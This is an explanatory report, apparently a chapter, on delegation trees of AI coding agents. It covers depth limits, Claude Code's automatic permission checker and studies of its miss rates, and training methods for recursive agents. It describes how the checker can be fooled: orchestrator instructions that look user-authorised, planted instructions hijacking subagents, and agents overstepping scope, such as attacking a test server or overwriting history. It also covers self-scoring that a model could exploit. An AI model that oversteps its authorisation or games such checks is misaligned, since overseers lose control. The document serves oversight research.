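| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 open threads |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 running in a session, with exemptions |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children for each agent |
| OpenAI's interface for programmers | No limit | 3 active in the whole tree |

One company chose a depth limit of one for a finished product and no limit for a building block. This choice and Anthropic's three changes in six weeks suggest that makers adjust these limits to suit the product and in response to users' complaints. Their documentation contains no derivation of a safe depth.

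### What the limits protect

Each limit guards against a different danger. A spending cap protects the user's money, whatever the shape of the agent tree. A limit on simultaneous agents protects the computer and slows spending, which gives a person more time to notice a problem. A depth limit prevents endless recursion, in which an agent passes its whole task to a subagent that does the same. In July, Anthropic also made its agents less likely to re-delegate an entire task. The 200-agent limit would have stopped an agent that kept starting new subagents in the same layer, but it also stopped long jobs that were going well, and Anthropic removed it after three weeks.

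None of these makers gives human oversight as the reason for the limit it sets. Anthropic refers to runaway trees and loops, and OpenClaw to runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator. OpenAI comes closest when it mentions predictability, since a person can supervise a predictable tree more easily, but it lists this alongside cost and doesn't elaborate. Anthropic does give oversight as a reason for labelling background notices, so it plainly considers oversight when designing other parts of the product.

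The depth limits do help a person's understanding as a side effect. The developer's warning goes through at most three handovers in Claude Code and five in OpenClaw, so it has fewer chances to be lost in Claude Code. A deeper tree might still do better work.

The limit of 20 running agents is much too high to serve the same purpose. Most of the experienced users Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four sessions at a time. At the writing and reading speeds those researchers cite, it would take at least 136 people to read along with 20 agents writing continuously.

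A limit designed for oversight would have to count something else, such as transcripts that no person has checked, and pause the tree when too many were waiting. If the developer spent ten minutes on each of the review's 155 transcripts, the agents would have to wait about 26 hours for her to read them, and most of the time saved by delegating would be lost.

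## Approving subagents' actions: people compared with an automatic checker

Approval prompts let a person stop a harmful command without reading whole transcripts, but a large tree produces far too many. If each of the security review's 155 subagents ran 20 commands that needed approval, and the developer took ten seconds on each, she would spend more than eight hours answering prompts.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic calls this model a classifier, and "checker" here means the same thing. Anthropic introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for Team plan customers, and made it the default on most plans in August 2026.

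### How the checker decides

Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review. So do most edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect them later in version control, the record of changes to the code. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent, go to the checker unless one of the user's rules settles them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker with two stages. In the first, the checker answers only yes or no to whether an action should be blocked, and it is instructed to err towards blocking. The action runs if the answer is no; otherwise, the checker looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage brought that down to 0.4%. But the second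 stage also allowed some actions that the first had rightly caught, so the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it should block, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including all of this, the checker got worse at catching agents that overstepped. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The current inputs are a compromise, and they leave the checker unable to tell whether an agent that cancels a job by its number looked the number up or made it up.

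When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. People who refuse an action themselves can find it confusing when the agent continues another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to reach 20 blocks by mistake, so reaching the limit usually means something is wrong, even if the checker only lacks information about the company's systems. When auto mode came out, Claude Code ended an unattended run at this point, since nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current manual page, *permission modes*, it now refuses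 the action and lets the agent keep working, so repeated attempts at forbidden actions no longer end an unattended run.

### Why every task looks authorised inside a subagent

The checker compares each action with what the user has asked for. In the main conversation, this protects the test server fairly well, because the developer has said that nobody should attack it. The checker treats a limit like that as a reason to block an action until the user lifts the limit.

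In a subagent's conversation, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. If the orchestrator writes "confirm each finding by attacking the test server", the order will look like the user's to a checker that reads only that conversation.

Reid and colleagues describe a more general version of this failure, the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. They think language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary security checks don't help much, because after several handovers a command can carry valid credentials but no longer be connected to anything the user authorised.

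### The checks at delegation and at return

Claude Code therefore applies the checker at three points. Before a subagent starts, the checker reviews its task and can refuse it. At this stage it can still detect that the orchestrator, not the user, came up with the task. While the subagent runs, each of its actions goes through the same review as in the main conversation, and setting a looser mode in the subagent's definition does not exempt it. When the subagent finishes, the checker reviews its actions and its report. If the checker finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a security warning at the top.

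The last check is there in case planted instructions hijack a subagent partway through its work. Anthropic doesn't explain why this check only warns, but there are good reasons for it to differ from the check at delegation, which can refuse a task. Refusing at that point does little harm, because nothing has happened yet and the orchestrator can write a better task. By the time a subagent reports back, it has already run its commands. Withholding the report would not undo them, and it would keep the parent from learning what needs repair. But the warning, like the header on every report, works only if the parent agent heeds it.

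The check at delegation works best when the orchestrator writes the bad idea into the task. In the security review, the tasks "look for vulnerabilities in the upload code" and "find out whether an attacker could write outside the upload folder" are both harmless, and the test server's address first appears in a command three layers down. Anthropic says subagents go through the same process recursively, so at the second handover the checker presumably compares the verifier's task with what the orchestrator told the reviewer. It would have the developer's own words to compare with only at the first handover.

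She could improve her chances by putting the warning in the standing instruction file, which the checker also receives. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action. A limit stated only in the conversation can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space.

### How closely people read prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users' settings are stronger evidence, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either run Claude Code that way or told it to stop asking about a shell command.

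Outside researchers have found the same habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approval to habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving, so it may be weak evidence of trust. Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make users more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

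To compare people with the checker directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

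Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused six that the checker allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Having these testers review the commands that the checker let through would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the checker were probably also harder for people to recognise.

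The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to make the switch. At 20 prompts per agent, the developer would pass 50 prompts during her third subagent.

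### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic makes the product and published these results while announcing that it would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something broke, so a developer with a production database to protect would probably read more carefully. The study shows that the checker beats people who click through prompts, as many do, but not that it beats a careful reviewer. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action. The gap is still very wide. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%.

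Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because a model did the grading and users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work is more dangerous.

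Anthropic commissioned outside firms to do some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the planted commands would still have gone through, and asks for more independent confirmation.

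People did better in a smaller independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven, more than four times the testers' rate. They may have done better because they answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language, but they were also different people judging different actions.

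In another of Yan's groups, a model let the safest actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. People approved 46% of those seven, so they did no better than the group that answered every prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation of fatigue that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Most of the remaining prompts in Yan's study did matter, but the reduction still didn't help. The prompts described each action neutrally, so stating a reason for concern might have helped. The result raises concern about Claude Code's fallback, which hands the decision back to a person after repeated blocks and relies on that person looking closely.

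### What the checker misses

Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate of false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

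A miss rate of 17% matters more in a large tree of agents. If five agents each attempt a dangerous action and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 61%, and with ten attempts it is 84%. But agents that run on the same model tend to err alike, so the checker may well stop all the attempts or none. Anthropic doesn't break down any of its figures by depth, and it is quite possible that the checker does worse three layers down, where the user's own words may be missing.

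The first independent test used requests that left the limits of the agent's permission unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The prompts varied in how vague they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to touch for each prompt. The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Among the 160 actions that reached the checker, it let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones.

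Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. A model labelled the actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with the model on 44.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and that of Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, approved 28 of 35. Stronger checking models did not reliably help. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker, it approved 10 on one occasion and 16 on another.

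Most of the problem was that the requests left out rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. The researchers then added a sentence saying what the agent could touch, such as only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and project. With that sentence, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the out-of-scope actions instead of 67%, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents themselves received the sentence before starting work, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

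| What Claude Code's checker had to judge | Dangerous or unauthorised actions stopped | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% |
| Planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 89% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests, April (Ji and colleagues) | 19% | 20% |
| Ambiguous requests, November (Yang and colleagues) | 33% | 42% |
| The same requests with the limits stated | 92% | 2% |

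The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a real developer would sometimes forget something. Still, the checker seems to work well when the danger is obvious or the limits are written down, and badly when the user hasn't stated the limits. For a subagent, any limit that no agent passed on is effectively unstated, so deep delegation probably resembles the ambiguous requests more than the planted commands.

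### Where human attention is best spent

People reject plans 13 times as often as they reject individual actions. Plans come up rarely and are written in prose, and reviewing one means judging whether it fits what the user wants, which she knows better than any checker. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give a reviewer the most information, while the usual prompt with a single raw command gives the least. More of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (about 65%) or chose a poor approach (54%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

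The 39% figure doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or design, and the user loses very little by rejecting a plan in Claude Code, because doing so just means "keep planning". Nobody has yet run the testers' experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

The better argument for reviewing plans comes from Yang and colleagues' result. The checker's main weakness is that it lacks information about the developer's limits, and plan approval is a good time for her to supply it. Writing one sentence, such as "run attacks only against a local copy, never against the test server", would take her a few seconds. She would also have to put it in the standing instructions or a rule, because she approves the plan before the tree of subagents exists and never sees the subagents' own plans.

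She could then save manual approval for a few actions that are hard to undo, as the customers in Vorwerck's account already do. Besides the engineer at Gusto, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro approves reviews of colleagues' code himself, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Going back to manual approval for everything would give up most of the benefit, since Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

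For the test server, she should choose a rule that forbids the action rather than one that asks her first. When Yan let participants set their own rules in advance, they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

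## What deeper and wider delegation gains, and what it costs

The developer could also protect the test server by running fewer agents, so that each one works from instructions closer to her own words. How much she would lose depends on how much better a larger tree of agents performs. Models trained to delegate can do much better with many layers, but tests of current commercial models often find small gains, or none, at a much higher price.

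### How Recursive Agent Optimization trains a model to delegate

Most agent systems take a finished model and give it a tool for starting subagents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to use that tool well. The agent works by writing short Python programs, which can call a function that starts a copy of the same model on a subtask. The copy begins with an empty context, can start further copies, and returns text or data to its parent. The parent decides how many copies to start, what to ask of them, and whether to run them in sequence or at the same time. The only fixed limits are on the depth of delegation and the number of steps each agent may take.

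The training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely. If every agent received the reward for the final result, a subagent that did its job perfectly would earn nothing whenever some other branch failed. So each agent is rewarded for its own task and for those it handed out:

*R* = *s* + *λ* × (average *s* of its direct subagents).

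Here *s* is an agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. With *λ* at 0.4, an agent that succeeds along with three of its four subagents receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. An agent that fails although all its subagents succeed receives 0.4.

Using an average for the bonus matters. In one trial, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful subagents instead, and the model started more and more of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Under that rule, the model gets a bonus of 8 for 20 trivial subtasks and 1 for doing the actual task. The success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. How many subagents a model starts can therefore depend on a training detail that the developer who later runs it never sees.

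In a tree shaped like the security review, the bottom layer holds 125 of the 156 agents, so it would dominate training without a correction. The method gives every layer equal weight, so the orchestrator's work counts as much as that of all 125 bottom-layer agents combined. It then compares each agent's reward with what the top agents earned in other attempts at the same task. In a crafting game, a model trained with separate scores for each agent and equal weight for each layer succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained with neither.

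Each subtask has to be checked for success. A program did this for the crafting game, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, did it for the other two benchmarks. The reward has no term for respecting the user's restrictions or for leaving a record that a person can follow.

### What the training gained

Gandhi and colleagues compared the trained trees with single agents they had trained on the same tasks. In TextCraft-Synth, the crafting game, an agent has to make an item whose ingredients must themselves be made. Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions, and DeepDive consists of questions that take a chain of web searches to answer.

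| Benchmark | Score, single agent | Score, tree | Seconds, single agent | Seconds, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | 0.73 | 0.96 | 36 | 20 |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 0.20 | 0.88 | 180 | 73 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.20 | 0.32 | 13 | 175 |
| DeepDive | 0.24 | 0.40 | 13 | 233 |

The times cover only tasks on which both arrangements had some success. Trees were faster at crafting because 84% of the delegated jobs ran in parallel with others. In DeepDive, where each search depends on the one before, fewer than 2% did. Trees used about 28 times as many tokens as single agents on DeepDive. On hard crafting tasks, they used a seventh as many, because a single agent has to reprocess its whole history at every step.

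More attempts did not make up for the lack of delegation. A single agent given 25 tries at each hard crafting task succeeded at least once on 48% of the tasks, far below the 88% reached with delegation. On an easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the single agent caught up with the tree of agents during training.

The models were small, with 4 billion parameters for crafting and web search and 30 billion for the transcripts. Much larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, had scored 0.37 on Oolong-Real, so a stronger model can be an alternative to a larger tree of agents.

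### Depths beyond those in training

For the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues trained the model only on medium tasks, whose recipes were four to six levels deep, and allowed at most six layers of delegation. In testing, they allowed up to twelve layers and added hard tasks with recipes seven to nine levels deep. The model still solved 88% of the hard tasks, sometimes delegating ten layers deep. It also used fewer layers when fewer were enough. On Oolong-Real, nearly all successful runs had a single layer of subagents, each reading part of the transcript.

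This is the best evidence so far that deep delegation can work, but crafting is an unusually favourable case. Every subtask is a smaller version of the task above it. The agents share one inventory, and a parent agent passes down little more than the names and quantities of the items it wants, so almost no information can be lost along the way. In the security review, each layer does a different kind of job, and the message must also include the developer's warning.

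Extra layers of delegation usually do harm when models haven't been trained for recursion. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested two layers on such models, and accuracy fell. On one question, DeepSeek v3.2 took 741.5 seconds to produce fewer than 12,000 tokens because it kept making calls to check its answer. In *DAR* (2026), which tests whether models can apply written rules, GPT-5.1 answered 86% of airline-policy cases correctly when asked directly, but only 12.5% when using a recursive setup. On yes-or-no questions about tax rules, its accuracy was nearly the same either way.

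Depth has a theoretical advantage. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that unlimited depth adds an exponential amount of computing power to a single context, while a fixed number of layers of delegation adds none. Products that cap depth give up that gain. But the theorem concerns what a system could compute in principle, and even a single layer helped on Oolong-Real.

### Agents that score their own branches

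Recursive Agent Optimization needs a judge for every subtask, which is expensive when the agents create thousands of subtasks. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model does most of the judging itself.

Before a parent hands over a subtask, it writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The rubric is then frozen, so nobody can fit it to what the subagent does. When the subagent has finished, another run of the same model reads its work and scores it:

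score = *g* × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …),

where *g* is 1 if the subagent completed the task and 0 if it did not, *w* is the weight of a criterion and *c* is how well the work meets it.

A model can write useless criteria, so some training steps teach it to write better ones. In those steps, several copies attempt the same subtask from the same starting point, and a program or outside judge grades each attempt. The model gets a higher reward if its rubric ranks successful attempts above failed ones. On TextWorld-Sync, a text game in which agents must coordinate, scoring with untrained rubrics gave a success rate of 51%, about the same as Recursive Agent Optimization. Rubric training raised the rate to 60%, and adding a reward for useful splitting raised it to 65%. Training needed about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge.

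The splitting reward does not discourage pointless extra layers of delegation. If the whole job succeeds, each act of delegation earns a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's bottom-level agents that lie beneath it. Under this formula, an agent that passes its entire task to one subagent earns the full reward.

The rubrics can help an outside overseer because they record, before each subagent starts, what it is supposed to achieve, and a person can read a list of criteria much faster than a transcript. In her review, the developer could search all 155 rubrics for mentions of the test server and look further into any agent whose rubric didn't mention it.

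The scores are less trustworthy than the rubrics, because one model sets the task, writes the criteria, does the work and marks it. If the parent never received the warning, it would leave it out of the rubric, and an agent that attacked the test server efficiently could earn full marks. Even if the rubric included the warning, such an agent might still score well. Suppose finding the vulnerability has a weight of 0.5, documenting it 0.3 and leaving the test server alone 0.2. An agent that attacks the server and does everything else well scores 0.8. A prohibition belongs in the gate *g*, where breaking it would reduce the score to zero.

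Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could learn to exploit its own scoring, so they tie rubric training to verified outcomes. In their tests, the trained model was as good as Kimi K3, a much stronger outside model, at choosing between two attempts at a subtask. But those tests measured success at the game, and an overseer also needs to know about harm that doesn't affect the result.

### What teams of current models cost

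Web applications should suit a team of agents because they divide naturally into parts such as a database and an interface. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), two current models built the same 50 applications, first as single agents and then as teams. Each team's lead agent could run up to five subagents at once, in a single layer. Other agents then tested each finished application by clicking through it.

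| Model and reasoning effort | Score, single | Score, team | Cost per app, single | Cost per app, team | Minutes, single | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

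Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. The results don't rule out useful gains in the other setups. For Opus at maximum effort, the plausible range runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Each setup ran only once. Still, raising the reasoning effort of a single Sol agent improved results more than using a medium-effort team, though it cost $4.82 instead of $3.07, and it left only one transcript to read.

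Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because each subagent resends its own copy of the specification and its working notes with every call to the model. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

Companies that sell these agents have started to advise less delegation. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends that businesses merge many of their subagents into one main agent, which loads specialised instructions when it needs them. This design often did better work at lower cost in several customers' systems. Anthropic noticed that companies tended to give each department its own subagent. It recommends keeping subagents where too much context measurably hurts performance, where parallel tasks need fresh contexts, or where one agent performs poorly with too many tools or conflicting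 instructions.

GitHub changed its coding agent, Copilot CLI, to handle simple jobs itself instead of delegating them to subagents. The main agent had often waited while subagents repeated its searches or looked for files in the wrong place. In a test on live users, the change cut failed tool calls per session by 23% and shortened the longest waits by about 5%, with no loss of quality. It also leaves developers fewer handovers to check, though GitHub made the change for speed and reliability.

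Checking on subagents can also fill the orchestrator's context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which four subagents saved roughly half the working time. When the orchestrator checked on their progress, it twice pulled in a full transcript of tens of thousands of tokens, which stayed in its context for the rest of the session. Ordinary software that watched the subagents and passed on only a warning would have avoided this. Garg also considered having the orchestrator ask for approval before it started any subagents, but dropped the idea because he expected to approve the requests without thinking about them.

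### How errors spread under different team structures

A team's structure determines who can catch a mistake before it reaches the final result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five structures on six benchmarks, giving each the same tools, instructions and total computation. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system only joins their answers together. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A centralised team has an orchestrator, and a hybrid team has one too but also lets its members exchange messages.

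| Structure | Tasks solved | Error amplification in transcripts | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 28 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It is not the ratio of failed tasks, which was 1.18, since independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%. Kim and colleagues put the range for that ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification by itself no longer predicted performance.

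The ranking is more useful than the ratios. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. An orchestrator helped particularly with omissions. Single agents failed to use something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, and centralised teams in 8%. This favours intermediate agents, which Williamson's model treats only as a source of loss. But the orchestrators in this study could compare their subagents' work with the original task, whereas a verifier in the second layer of the security review can compare work only with what a reviewer wrote.

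All the teams had a single layer of subagents, so the study has no figures for how errors spread with depth. To review everything a centralised team did, an overseer has to read about four times as many turns.

Results varied much more by task than by structure. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where one agent can study company filings while another reads the news. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. Recursive Agent Optimization gained most on a very similar game, but the hard tasks in that game took a single agent about 250 steps, while many of the Minecraft tasks took only a few. The teams still split these short tasks, assigning one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. Extra agents also tended to hurt when a single agent already solved more than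 about 45% of the tasks, although Sol improved from 77.6%.

### When splitting a task pays

There is a general argument against splitting. A subagent's report is derived from what the subagent read, so it can't contain more information about the right answer than the original material did. If *Y* is the answer, *C* the full context and *M* the message, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, drew the conclusion that one agent with the same amount of thinking should do at least as well as a team. In their tests on questions that link several facts, it did, except when the thinking budget was too small to be useful.

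The argument assumes that the agent makes full use of everything in its context, and long contexts make models less reliable. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh that decline against the loss at each handover. In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent gets about 1% of transactions wrong. An agent that keeps its whole history gets 5% wrong by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each handover to a new agent adds about a 2% risk of failure. These assumptions give the following chances of a perfect ledger:

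| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every 5 transactions | New agent every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 22% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 16% | 5% |

Splitting a job among agents helps much more on long jobs than on short ones, where it makes little difference, but splitting too finely loses much of the gain. MAKER could use a new agent for every move because each handover included the exact position of the disks, so no information was lost.

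Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration. They then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that five-step agents would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they did not test shorter ledgers, where the switch should occur.

Whether delegation helps depends on more than a job's length, because some long jobs are hard to divide. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a network of steps, with a link wherever one step needs the result of another. A job splits well at a link whose removal would leave two separate pieces, because a single message can then carry everything the second piece needs. The paper's coding tasks had few such links, and a single agent usually did at least as well as any team. On everyday office tasks, a single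 agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 53.6, while a team that split the work only at predicted links of this kind scored 71.8.

Adding layers did not help, even on the tasks that suited splitting. With at most four agents, the score on the office tasks was 71.8 with one layer, 66.4 with two and 63.2 with three. Adding agents helped only up to four, about the number of parts in each task. The models had no special training in recursive delegation, so the result is a better guide to current tools than to systems trained for it.

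### When a shallower tree is also easier to oversee

A developer has to choose between capability and oversight when a job is too large for one agent's context and its parts barely depend on one another. A single agent that reads everything will miss things, and a tree of agents will produce more transcripts than the developer can read. These jobs mostly need wider delegation rather than deeper delegation, though. On Oolong-Real, one layer of delegation was enough, so the top agent instructed each reading agent directly.

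The first split in the security review is of this kind, because the payments code and the upload code can have separate reviewers. The last split is different, because tracing the file name, building the program and trying the attack are steps in one investigation, and each depends on what the others find. A single verifier would probably do all three at least as well. Without the bottom layer, the review has 30 subagents instead of 155, and the warning could be lost at two handovers instead of three. The 25 verifiers would have longer transcripts, but each transcript would contain a whole investigation.

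Splitting work into subgoals can also help an overseer. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, and reports that splitting the work made progress easy to follow. Splitting improved the output of Gemini 3 but worsened that of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The subgoals were precise statements that software could check, unlike most subagents' reports.

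Few of these studies measure oversight. Most record scores, tokens, money and time, and the remark about *WybeCoder* is an observation by its builders, who did not test whether a person could spot a fault. A direct comparison would plant the same harmful act in a shallow delegation tree and a deep one, give people equal time with each, and count how often they found it before it did damage. Until someone does that, developers can calculate how many dollars an extra layer costs but can only guess how much control they lose by adding it.

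## A thousand agents proving Fermat's Last Theorem

A job that needs wide rather than deep delegation can use a great many agents. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper, which other mathematicians had to check by reading it. The agents wrote their version in Lean, a language for stating mathematics so precisely that software can verify it.

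### From dozens of agents to a thousand

Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September, as Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for this kind of mathematics that keeps a shared map of how each statement depends on smaller ones. Agents could break statements into parts themselves and look up which unproved parts were ready to work on.

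For the November run, Anthropic replaced the platform with general tools. Each agent had a command line, a file editor and its own branch of a shared code repository, and all of them could use the same database. Anthropic told the lead to divide the work and told the helpers to expect assignments from it. Nobody steered the team, though it received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

| | September | November |
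|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction during the run | One researcher | None |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text written by the agents | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

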